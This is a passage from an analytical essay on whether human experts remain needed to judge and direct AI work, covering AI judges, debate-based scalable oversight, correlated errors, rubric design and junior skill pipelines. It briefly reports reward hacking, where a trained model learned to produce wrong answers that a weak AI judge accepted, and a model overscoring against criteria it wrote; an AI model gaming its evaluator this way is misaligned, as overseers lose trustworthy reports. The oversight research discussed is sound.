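| Hisada and colleagues | Balanced F1 (1 is perfect) | 0.80 to 0.85 | 0.76 |
| *What Users Cannot See* | Kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.63 to 0.72 | 0.40 to 0.80 |
| *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, task quality | Correlation | 0.42 | 0.47 |

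The AI graders in the Japanese test were probably about as good as a single doctor, although the comparison makes them seem better. Their score measures agreement with a verdict that doctors had reached together, which removes some of each doctor's quirks. The two doctors scored 0.86 and 0.90 against that verdict, but they had an advantage because their own judgments had gone into it.

AI systems may still be the best judges many organisations can get. In the study of emotional support, the AI judges' ratings agreed with the experts' better than ordinary people's ratings did. The kappa between ordinary people and the experts was 0.41 to 0.53.

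AI judges agree less with human graders when the standard is vaguer. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, agreement between AI judges and human graders on task quality was 88% as high as agreement among the humans, but it was only 58% and 66% as high on two more subjective rubrics. In the review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), correlations between AI judges and experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.94 across 13 studies, with a median of 0.69. Open-ended counselling was among the tasks with the lowest correlations.

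Legal work gives less reason for confidence in AI judges and in rubrics. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write legal documents at three levels of quality. For each task, 51 lawyers either scored the documents with a rubric written by legal experts or compared them two at a time. The lawyers' comparisons recovered the intended order well, with an average rank correlation of 0.91. Their rubric scores hardly recovered it (0.15), and scoring took more than twice as long. However, the better documents also tended to be longer, and Yang and colleagues estimate that length was associated with about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference for them.

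GPT-5.4's rankings correlated only weakly with the lawyers' rankings, at 0.20 with rubrics and 0.38 with comparisons. The rubric figure is weak evidence of the model's judgment, because an AI judge that matched the lawyers' rubric scores perfectly would have been almost as bad as GPT-5.4 at recognising the better document.

### Helping a judge who knows less

A company could instead keep a person as the judge and use AI to reduce how much that person needs to know. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues let non-experts consult an unreliable model while answering hard questions. The non-experts did better with the model than either they or the model did alone. Later work has been less encouraging. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which people judged long answers by GPT-4. All of them could research the answers online, and half also had guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its claims.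 The paper concludes that it is hard to give meaningful help to people who know that a system is usually right.

OpenAI published work in 2024 on models that criticise code, following similar work on summaries in 2022. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that such critiques helped people find flaws, but the models also reported flaws that weren't there. In the 2022 work, larger models were better critics, but their own output was harder to criticise.

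Two sets of experiments from 2024 clarified the limits of debate. Khan and colleagues asked judges questions about a passage that only the debaters could read. Debate helped, partly because the debaters could quote the passage. Kenton and colleagues also gave judges tasks with nothing hidden, such as mathematics and logic problems. On these, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. So some of the benefit came from finding evidence rather than from better judgment. Debate is therefore more useful to a manager who hasn't read a 500-page contract than to one who has read it but doesn't understand it.

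*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects, such as supersonic aircraft. By design, about half of the judges started with a false belief about the subject. Each judge chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer instead, accuracy didn't improve.

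The gain is real, but these judges were still far from expert after the debate, since guessing between two statements would give 50%. Weighted voting among several judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be chance. Both models were right so often before the debate that it had little to add.

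Elasky and colleagues help explain why results vary so much. In their version, one model solves a coding or logic problem, a critic says whether it agrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge at recognising a correct solution, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once it had a critic to rely on, similar to automation bias in people. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement.

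If debate needs a critic that is better than the judge, it matters how much better the critic can be. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with Elo ratings. In chess, where these ratings come from, a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 1 point in 11 games. They modelled a chain in which a trusted model judges a somewhat stronger one, which then judges a stronger one still. With a total gap of 400 points, they calculated a 51.7% chance that every debate in the chain would succeed, and a lower chance for stronger systems.

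One finding is more favourable to AI judges. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge in a debate. On another set, neither ability changed much. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may be more persuasive.

### When two checkers share blind spots

Defenders of premise 4 can reply, as Catalini and colleagues do, that an AI judge's errors may be correlated with those of other AI judges or of the AI that did the work. Suppose one AI checker misses 100 of 1,000 faulty pieces of work. The more a second checker's mistakes overlap with the first's, the fewer of those 100 it will catch.

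| Second checker | Faults it misses alone | Faults both miss |
|---|---|---|
| An AI whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's | 100 | 10 |
| An AI that misses half of what the first one misses | 100 | 50 |
| An AI with exactly the same blind spots | 100 | 100 |
| A human expert whose mistakes are unrelated | 300 | 30 |

The expert misses three times as many faults as any of the AI checkers. Even so, adding the expert to the first AI checker catches more faults than adding the AI checker that shares half of the first one's mistakes. This is a good argument for keeping experts even when AI checkers outperform them. The argument is weaker if people and AI find the same cases hard, as the pathology trial suggested they sometimes do. The table also leaves out the expert's false alarms.

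Researchers measure such overlap by comparing how often two checkers are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance. The formula, called *error consistency*, is

(observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

Two checkers that each catch 90% of faults, and whose mistakes are unrelated, would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of the faulty pieces. The two AI checkers whose mistakes half overlap agree on 90%, because out of 1,000 faulty pieces they both catch 850 and both miss 50. Their error consistency is the agreement beyond chance (0.08) divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance (0.18), or 0.44.

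Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this formula to account for which wrong answers two models give and how confident they are. They then had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. Llama had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

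Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Using judges from different developers should still help. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites research in which a panel of small models from different families agreed with human raters more than one large model did. But if the trend has continued since these models came out, judges from different developers may be less independent of one another than they used to be.

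A second AI judge is less useful when some of its mistakes overlap with the first judge's, but it still helps. In the table, a second judge that misses half of the faults the first one missed cuts the total missed from 100 to 50. A company can measure how much two judges' mistakes overlap if it knows the right answers for some of the work.

### Who checks the judge?

To rely on an AI judge, someone has to find out whether it is right. If another AI judge does that, someone has to check the second judge, and so on. Agreement among the judges doesn't end this chain of checks. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) used disagreements among five AI judges to find unclear parts of rubrics, and had a model rewrite those parts. On one of three datasets, the judges then agreed more with each other, but their agreement with experts did not increase. On the other two, neither kind of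 agreement improved enough to meet the criteria Han and Kim had set in advance.

Developers of automated research systems can easily leave the problem unsolved. Ding and colleagues found nine systems that ran a complete cycle of experiments and checks. Seven checked their work only by re-running things mechanically. The developers of the eighth claimed a stronger check, but nobody outside had confirmed it. The ninth, the only one with an externally validated check, relied on physical measurements and predates language-model agents.

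One way to validate an AI judge without expert reading is to compare its verdicts with physical measurements or other real-world results. For example, a software company can compare an AI judge's verdicts on old code changes with the bugs that users later reported. This gives the judge the kind of track record that Goldman recommends novices consult. The method works less well in law because, as Yang and colleagues note, a strong brief can lose when the facts are against the client.

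Where outcomes are slow or misleading, experts can grade a small random sample. *LexRubric* (2026) tested an AI judge of legal work by having three experts score 50 cases, which cost about $221. The AI judge agreed with the experts on 79% of individual criteria. Hisada and colleagues used 997 judgments by doctors to choose a grader, which then made about 55,000 judgments of 18 models' replies with the Japanese rubrics alone.

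A sample can also correct for a judge's mistakes. Suppose an AI judge passes 60% of a company's reports. Experts grade a sample and find that the judge passes 90% of sound reports and 30% of faulty ones. The true share of sound reports is then

(0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 50%.

The experts have corrected the overall figure without reading most of the reports. The precision of such estimates depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the total number of reports. If a judge is wrong in 10% of cases, experts can estimate that rate to within about 3 percentage points by checking a random sample of 400 grades, whether the judge has graded ten thousand reports or ten million.

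The correction doesn't identify which reports are faulty, though, and small samples provide little evidence about rare, serious errors. If experts find no serious error in 400 reports that the judge passed, the true rate could still be about 0.75%, or 7,500 serious errors in a million reports. Experts would have to check about 30,000 reports without finding a serious error to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. They could find rare errors faster by focusing on reports where two AI judges disagree, but they would miss the faults that both judges overlook.

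Experts' grades need validating too, so the regress is a weaker argument for human judges in particular. The two Japanese doctors agreed on only about three-quarters of their shared judgments. Experts may also disagree for good reasons. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three Thai bar examiners and 26 AI judges graded the same 15 answers. They agreed where the marking rules were explicit, but where the rules didn't cover a point, the examiners split between two coherent readings and the AI judges overwhelmingly followed the majority. A company that picks the AI judge closest to its experts' average may lose the minority view without knowing it existed.

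### Who writes the criteria?

Validating an AI judge doesn't show that it has the right criteria, and models have been worse at choosing criteria than at applying them. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had AI judges pick the better response in each of 1,147 pairs. The judges were about 27 percentage points more accurate with human-written rubrics than with their own. The models tended to miss unstated requirements, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people.

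Zhang and colleagues chose pairs that a superficial judgment would often get wrong, so the gap is probably smaller in everyday work. Thinking of rest breaks also takes common sense rather than professional training. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports a further risk in professional work. In *ProfBench* (2025), a benchmark for chemistry, physics, consulting and finance, a model gave scores that were too high when it had also written the grading criteria.

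The Japanese study suggests that AI can do much of the drafting if experts review it. GPT-5.5 proposed adapted versions of the criteria, and specialists accepted 81% of these and rewrote only 4% from scratch. Hisada and colleagues report that they relied on doctors to change the rubrics' points and structure. But they had told the model not to make such changes, so the study can't show whether the model could have made them well.

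Experts' criteria had faults too. More than a third of the problems the Japanese team corrected during quality control came from the original HealthBench. One rubric gave 7 points for stopping a medication and took away 10 for stopping the same one.

### When the work changes

A judge that was reliable last year may not be reliable on this year's work. In one of the Japanese conversations, a user describes chest pain, and Claude Opus 5.5 correctly told the user to call 119, the Japanese number for an ambulance. The original rubric came from a Brazilian case and required Brazilian emergency numbers. The reply scored 0.51 with a direct translation of that rubric and 0.84 with the adapted one. None of the 54 replies the researchers collected met the old criterion about emergency numbers, while 48 met the new one.

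The AI grader applied the criterion it was given, and the error was in the criterion. The overall results would not have revealed the error, because the 18 models ranked in much the same order under both sets of rubrics. Catching it took someone who knew how to call an ambulance in Japan, which requires no medical training. Other adaptations did require medical training, such as replacing American blood-pressure categories with Japanese ones.

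Training can also make a judge less reliable, because a model that learns from a judge's scores may learn to exploit its mistakes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using verdicts from a weaker AI judge, which was kept unchanged. The model soon learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. When a second model criticised each answer, the judge remained accurate throughout training. The researchers could measure this because they knew the right answers. Without an answer key, a company would need fresh expert grades or real outcomes to notice that its judge was becoming less accurate.

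### How much expert time is left

Suppose a company uses AI for 20 kinds of work, and experts grade 400 random outputs of each kind every three months. That makes 32,000 grades a year. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* took a median of 4.7 minutes per grade with a rubric. At that speed, the 32,000 grades would take about 2,500 hours, or the working time of one or two people. Grading a million outputs would take about 78,000 hours. If the company's output doubled, grading all of it would take twice as long, but grading the samples would take the same time.

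Where AI judges work tolerably well, the need for expert checking depends more on how varied the work is and how often it changes than on its volume. This weakens the first conclusion's prediction that more AI output will make experts ever scarcer. But the saving in expert time can disappear if even very rare errors are unacceptable. To show that serious errors slip through in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, the company would need experts to grade 30,000 cases of each kind of work and find no such errors. For all 20 kinds, that would take about 47,000 hours, even if the company did it only once.

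Besides applying a rubric, the experts who remain have to work out whether a disagreement with the AI judge is a mistake or a defensible difference of view, and recognise when a criterion no longer fits the work. Their grades are useful only if they are right in some cases where the judge is wrong. If an AI judge became better than every available expert, a sample of expert grades would count some of its correct verdicts as errors, and the experts would face Bainbridge's impossible task again. Only real outcomes, or evidence that anyone can check, could then show how good the judge was.

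## Directing AI: choosing aims and standards

Experts' grades and real outcomes can show roughly how often an AI judge is right. Suppose instead that anyone could use a perfect checker, which would report correctly whether any piece of work meets any given criterion. Nobody would need an expert to look for errors, but somebody would still have to choose the criterion. The value of human skill would then depend on what that person needs to know.

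### A perfect checker

Say a town wants a footbridge. At present, an engineer must translate "people can cross it safely for a century" into properties that someone can measure before the bridge opens, such as the strength of the steel. With the perfect checker, the town council could just ask whether the bridge will still be standing in 100 years. Much of an engineer's knowledge is about how designs lead to results, and the council could state this criterion without it.

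The council could still ask for the wrong thing. London's Millennium Bridge closed two days after it opened in 2000 because it swayed sideways as crowds walked across it. A council that asked only whether the bridge would stay up would have missed the problem. Anyone can understand the question "Will walkers feel the bridge sway?", but somebody has to think to ask it. An engineer who has maintained old bridges would probably think of other questions, such as whether workers can replace worn parts without closing the bridge for months.

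A pianist with cancer might ask for the treatment most likely to keep them alive for five years, without knowing that some cancer drugs damage the nerves in the hands. They could get a treatment that meets their criterion but ends their career. An experienced doctor knows to raise the subject, but only the pianist can say how much risk of an earlier death they would accept to keep playing.

A school might ask for a mathematics course that gets 90% of its pupils through an exam. Many courses could do that, including one that puts most pupils off studying mathematics again. Good teachers would add criteria to rule that course out. They couldn't settle every disagreement this way, though, because an extra hour of mathematics means an hour less of something else. Parents may disagree about whether to spend that hour on algebra or music even if they know equally much about teaching.

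So even with the checker, the user still has to think of the outcomes that matter and decide how to trade them off. The user could get help thinking of the outcomes by asking, "Would a panel of experienced engineers approve this bridge?" The user would then be relying on the engineers' standards without knowing what they were. This works only if such engineers exist, and how well it works depends on how well their experience fits the bridge.

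The pianist could go further and ask the checker, "Would I still prefer this treatment if I had lived with the results of each one?" If that question has an answer, the checker could give it, and the pianist would need hardly any medical knowledge. The school can't do the same, because its parents would give different answers and someone has to decide whose answer counts.

### Competence and authority

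People often conflate two arguments for having humans make such choices. The *competence argument* is that people with practice in a field choose better problems, standards and trade-offs. Sumner's decision to convert all of Bun at once, for example, came from experience porting code by hand. The *authority argument* is that people should decide because the aims are theirs, or because someone must answer for the result.

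If an AI system made better choices than people did, even by those people's own standards, the competence argument would favour letting the AI choose. The authority argument would be as strong as before. Adults, for example, can refuse an operation that every surgeon recommends without having to show that they know more than the surgeons. Only the competence argument gives a direct reason to maintain experts' skills.

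### Knowing how much each outcome matters

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) divides a decision into *prediction* and *judgment*. Prediction means finding out what situation the decision-maker is in. Judgment means working out how good or bad each action would be in each situation, which is a much narrower meaning than domain judgment. A bank that knows a card payment is fraudulent will refuse it. If the bank isn't sure, it has to judge how much worse it is to approve a fraudulent payment than to refuse a legitimate one.

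Their medical example is a scan that shows a mass in a patient's liver. A machine reports a 66.6% chance that the mass is benign, a 33.3% chance that it is cancer and a 0.1% chance that it isn't real. Leaving aside the last possibility, a biopsy is worthwhile if

chance of cancer × harm of missing it > chance of no cancer × harm of a needless biopsy.

At these odds, the doctor should do the biopsy if missing a cancer is more than about twice as bad as a needless biopsy. If a better scan put the chance of cancer at 5%, missing it would have to be more than 19 times as bad to justify the biopsy. Someone else has to judge how bad each error is, because the machine only estimates the chance of cancer.

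Agrawal and colleagues conclude that judgment usually complements prediction, so each makes the other more valuable. Their model shows why, here with illustrative numbers. Suppose a patient has one of two equally likely conditions. Waiting is worth 6 on some scale, and an operation is worth 10 or 0, depending on how the patient would feel about living with its effects. Until the patient thinks this through, the operation is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0 for each condition.

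| | Nobody knows which condition it is | AI identifies the condition |
|---|---|---|
| The patient hasn't thought it through | 6 | 6 |
| The patient has thought it through | 7 | 8 |

A patient who hasn't thought it through should wait even after a perfect diagnosis, since the operation is worth only 5 on average. A patient who has thought it through but has no diagnosis should choose the operation only if it would be worth 10 in both conditions. That happens a quarter of the time, so the average is 7. With a diagnosis, the operation is the right choice half the time, so the average is 8. Thinking it through is therefore worth 1 point without the AI and 2 points with it.

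One exception is people who already work out their preferences quickly. Further improvement in their judgment can be worth less once AI makes the diagnosis, because without a diagnosis they may have to think about both conditions, and thinking faster saves time on each.

This model supports the first conclusion less than it seems to. Agrawal and colleagues assume that only humans can exercise judgment, and say so in a footnote. Also, the judgment in the table belongs to the patient, who needs a clear description of life after the operation but no medical training. Agrawal and colleagues themselves ask whether a radiologist is the best person to weigh the harms of a biopsy.

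A later model comes closer to the competence argument. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, consider a worker who improves a design again and again until they can't think of another improvement. They call the ability to spot improvements *opportunity judgment*. If g is the chance of spotting one each time, the expected value of the whole process is

g / (1 − g) × net gain from each improvement.

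Raising g from 80% to 90% raises the first factor from 4 to 9. If each improvement is worth 1, this adds 5 to the total. If a better tool makes each improvement worth 2, the same increase in g adds 10. In this model, opportunity judgment always complements the tool, but knowing which action suits which situation doesn't always, because people put in less effort when they have the tool.

Spotting improvements to a bridge probably takes some knowledge of bridges, which favours people with practice. But in the basic model, g is the worker's own ability, and the tool doesn't change it. An AI system that suggested improvements could raise g for everyone, perhaps most for beginners. Catalini and colleagues make a similar objection to the whole approach, arguing that AI agents increasingly take on the judgment that such models reserve for people. So far, AI systems have often overlooked unstated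 requirements, as the RubricBench experiments found, but neither model includes a reason why they always would.

### Can AI learn what people want?

If people's preferences are all that AI lacks, people could state them, or AI could infer them from past choices. In 2019, Agrawal and colleagues saw no way for AI to work out human preferences outside simple experiments in closed environments. Today a patient can spend an hour answering a language model's questions about what they fear most and what they would give up to avoid it.

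Their own paper describes how companies could automate judgment without understanding it. In common situations, people already know the best action, so a programmer can write it into the machine. In situations too rare to predict, the machine can follow a safe default. People use judgment in the cases in between. Better prediction at first creates more of these cases, but it also gives the company more human decisions to study and perhaps to program.

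However, past choices can mislead. A bank that refuses many honest payments may care a great deal about preventing fraud, or it may overestimate how common fraud is. Its refusals look the same either way, so a system that copied them could be repeating a mistake rather than following the bank's preference.

People's aims may also change, and in that case Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, recommends keeping preferences separate from the predictive model. In the biopsy example, the machine would report only the chance of cancer, so a patient who came to fear surgery more could change the threshold without needing a new model. But Gans favours building preferences into the model when people have trouble applying the decision rule themselves.

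A deeper reply is that some preferences form only while people do the work. A teacher may plan to cover twelve topics, then in the third week come to value the pupils' arguments about one problem more than the next two topics. No interview before the course could have revealed this preference, because the teacher didn't have it yet.

This is plausible, but it doesn't show that the teacher had to write the plan. The preference changed in the classroom, and could have changed just as easily if AI had written the plan. Someone who compares ten AI designs for a bridge may also learn more about what they want than someone who spends the same time drawing one. The reply works best when people find out what they think by producing something, as they often do when writing an essay. In those cases, it shows that the person whose aims matter has to take part, and in medicine that person is usually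 the patient.

### Consent and accountability

Under the authority argument, the people who decide don't need to be able to do the work themselves, but other conditions apply. If patients should decide because the lives are theirs, they need to understand the main options and their likely effects, and be free to refuse. If a minister should decide because someone must be accountable for a bridge, others must be able to demand the minister's reasons and impose consequences when things go wrong.

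People who direct AI need to understand what they are agreeing to. A minister who can't follow the case for a bridge design can take the blame for it but can't explain it. If the only explanation comes from the AI system that proposed the design, the minister's consent is informed only to the extent that the explanation is honest. A perfect checker would solve this by confirming each claim. Without one, the minister has reason to want an independent adviser who knows about bridges, so the people in charge may still need human experts.

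Gan's model of employment relies on a version of the authority argument. It gives the human labour needed for an occupation's output as

e × s + (1 − e) × r,

where e is the share of tasks that are execution, s is the human labour each of those tasks needs, and r is the share of evaluation labour that stays human however capable AI becomes. Suppose that e is 0.6 and r is 0.5. As AI reduces s from 1 towards 0, human labour falls from 0.8 towards 0.2, but never below it.

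That floor exists because Gan assumes r is greater than zero, on the grounds that people can't fully delegate responsibility. Gan says the employment data don't identify r. The model also uses the same r for every occupation, although Gan expects licensing and liability rules to make it vary.

The assumption also affects the model's other predictions. If AI cuts human execution labour by 10%, total human labour falls by 7.5% in an occupation where e is 0.6 and by 5.7% where e is 0.4. If r were zero, total labour would fall by 10% in both occupations. So the model can show what follows if some evaluation stays human, but it isn't evidence that some will, because it assumes so from the start.

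Liability may also be easier to transfer than Gan assumes. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to sell insured results, with an underwriter paying when an AI system fails. They count underwriting among the main jobs left for people, along with directing AI and verifying its work. But an insurer could rely on a system's track record, as Goldman's novice would, to set many of its prices without being able to do the system's work. Insurance compensates people for a failure but doesn't give them anyone who can explain the decision.

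### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies argued publicly about authority in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Supporters of this view compare it to self-driving cars, saying it makes sense for people to drive much less once the cars are demonstrably safer than human drivers.

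Mills also quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. By contrast, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Castro (2026), in the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

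In reply, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He said he opposes AI governing society but often favours AI completing a task such as designing a cancer drug. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, adds that Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's reply didn't address his earlier remarks.

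The comparison with self-driving cars is the competence argument applied in AI's favour. The quoted objections to a handover rest on authority instead. Amodei made this clearest in an earlier remark, which Mills also reported, that in many cases people will "want to stay in charge" even though AI would decide better. Someone could agree with all three executives about who should govern and still see no need for doctors or engineers to keep practising.

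The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. People could then keep the right to decide without knowing what they were deciding. Most voters have never understood finance in detail, but they could listen to people who did and who disagreed with each other in public.

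## Training the next generation of evaluators

People who understand finance well enough to argue about it in public mostly started with junior work, such as building spreadsheets and drafting reports. AI now does much of that work. The argument's second conclusion is that skill will therefore shrink unless people deliberately maintain it, and later generations will inherit less. Experts who learned their jobs before AI can hide the problem for a while, and Bainbridge suspected that former manual operators did the same.

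### How junior work becomes senior judgment

Gan models one person's skill and the number of senior people separately. The equation for skill is

skill next year = (1 − a) × skill this year + what this year's execution work teaches,

where a is the share of skill that fades in a year. Suppose a is 10% and a full year of execution work adds 10 points. Skill then levels off at 100, where each year's gain equals the loss. If AI takes over half the work and the person learns half as much, skill falls to about 80 after five years and eventually to 50.

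The equation for senior people is

seniors next year = (1 − b) × seniors this year + c × beginners hired L years ago,

where b is the share of seniors who leave each year, c is the share of beginners who become senior, and L is how long that takes. Gan's example sets b at 3.3%. Suppose a profession has 1,000 seniors, beginners need ten years to become senior, and companies permanently cut their hiring of beginners by 20%.

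| Years after the cut | Seniors |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 1,000 |
| 15 | 969 |
| 20 | 943 |
| 31 | 899 |
| Eventually | 800 |

The profession looks healthy for ten years, and after fifteen it has lost only 3% of its seniors. If companies noticed the loss then and went back to hiring as before, the number of seniors would keep falling for another ten years, to about 920, because the beginners they hadn't hired in the meantime would be missing.

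A profession's capacity to check work is the number of seniors multiplied by their average skill. If the number of seniors fell from 1,000 to 800 and their average skill halved, capacity would fall to 40% of its original level. Only the drop in skill would be evidence for premise 3, because any profession that promotes from within will have fewer seniors if it takes on fewer beginners.

The model may also exaggerate the loss of skill, because it counts only execution as practice, and people may learn from reviewing too.

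### Lost apprenticeships

Catalini and colleagues call the break in this supply of experts the "Missing Junior Loop". They also describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which experts turn their own experience into training data for the systems that replace them. Each expert may have good reason to do this even if the profession suffers. The developers who wrote down their standards for Cognition's benchmark did something similar, because a company can use written standards to train a model as well as to grade one.

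The two problems partly offset each other. If experts could write down everything they know, AI could probably learn to judge the work, and the shortage of juniors would matter much less. If they can't, AI won't fully replace them, and the part they can't write down is what juniors most need to learn from them. The worst case is in between, where experts have written down enough for companies to stop hiring beginners but not enough for AI to judge the work well.

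### Why a company may train too little

Even a company that expects to need experts may not train them. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) builds on the economist Gary Becker's 1962 explanation of why. Suppose a company can spend $50,000 on training that makes a worker $80,000 more productive over the following years. If the skill is just as useful at other companies, a rival can hire the worker away by offering higher wages. The company must match those wages to keep the worker, so it may never recover its $50,000. Becker concluded that workers would pay for such training themselves, by accepting lower wages while they learned.

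AI can make that bargain harder to strike. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models beginners who learn by working alongside an expert. They have no savings, and they can't borrow because no lender can repossess what they learn. Since their wages can't fall below zero, they can offer the best experts only their labour, and machines that do entry-level work make that labour less valuable.

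In Ide's model, each beginner eventually becomes as skilled as their teacher. Suppose the best expert in a field has a skill of 10 and employs four beginners. A machine then does half of the beginners' work, and two of them move to an expert with a skill of 6. All four still have jobs and get practice, and total output rises because the second expert can now afford to hire. But the average skill of the next generation falls from 10 to 8.

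AI can also have the opposite effect. If it saves the best expert enough time to run three teams of two, six beginners instead of four learn from that expert. Ide thinks the early evidence on AI fits the first case better, but says it doesn't yet show where the affected beginners went. Counting entry-level jobs could miss this kind of loss.

Garicano and Rayo (2025) study the narrower question of whether an apprenticeship is still worthwhile for one expert and one beginner once AI is available. Ide's model adds competition among beginners for the best teachers.

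Singh and colleagues take the perspective of a company whose AI system does the work better than its workers but sometimes fails. The company chooses how much of the work to involve people in. Involving them more reduces output today but builds their skill for the next failure. If workers never change jobs, the company gives the most practice to the least skilled, because they have the most to learn and are the easiest to bring up to a useful level.

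When workers can leave, practice also becomes a way to attract them, especially where companies pay similar wages. Extra skill is worth most to workers who are already good, so a company may give them practice that would otherwise have gone to beginners. If workers don't care much about learning, companies provide less practice than they would if nobody could leave, as Becker's reasoning suggests. Even when two companies are identical, one can train people while the other hires from the shared pool of workers.

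In this model, more capable AI increases practice when workers are mobile, because they have more to learn from it. More reliable AI can increase or reduce practice. *The Institutional Window* (2026) draws out an awkward consequence of reliability, which it credits to Singh and colleagues. It assumes that people learn from the cases they work on in which the AI fails, and lose skill on the cases they leave to the AI. To keep their skill steady, they must work on at least this share of cases:

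d / (g × f + d),

where f is how often the AI fails, g is how much people learn from failures and d is how fast skill fades. As f approaches zero, the share approaches 100%. In the paper's radiology example, doctors would have to read more than nine scans in ten without letting the AI decide. A hospital that did this would get little benefit from having the AI.

The paper also considers what happens if people learn something from checking correct output. The next table sets g at ten times d, purely for illustration.

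| How often the AI fails | Share of cases people must work on if only failures teach | Share if correct output teaches a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 34% |
| 1% | 91% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 50% |

Even a little learning from correct work makes a large difference. In the last column, the share never exceeds half, however reliable the AI becomes. So the resources needed to keep people skilled depend heavily on how much they learn from correct work, which few of the studies of skill loss measured.

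### Hiring since 2022

The supply of future experts has begun to fall in some places, but it isn't clear that AI is the cause. The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations where AI could affect the largest share of the work, and rose by about 10% in the rest. Employment of this age group in the more exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 is about 0.81).

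Companies mostly reduced this group by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Gan describes a similar pattern in Hosseini and Lichtinger's study of about 65 million workers' résumés. At firms that advertised for people to introduce generative AI, junior employment fell by about 9% relative to other firms within six quarters, while senior employment showed no break in trend.

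*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, adds a finding that fits the theory of lost apprenticeships. Employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely on knowledge from books, and rose among experienced workers in occupations that rely on knowledge from practice. If AI is replacing book knowledge and complementing practical knowledge, companies may be cutting the jobs through which young people would gain practical knowledge.

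But Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their results are descriptive and don't measure AI's effect. The gap shrinks when they account for education, it's larger than in national surveys, and some of the occupations had been diverging before ChatGPT existed. Remote work is another possible cause, because jobs people can do from home tend to be jobs AI can do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap when they control for remote work, but in hiring data that Gan cites, Lambert and Schindler found that the AI effect shrank sharply, and often disappeared, once they included it.

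The evidence from France is similar. In *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post from October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the reduction at 75,000 contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts are also ending, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively doesn't differ significantly from employment elsewhere. If young people with jobs are staying in them longer, some may be learning more than before.

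Youth hiring has also declined in Canada, but Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was to blame, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, partly because firms still use AI only modestly.

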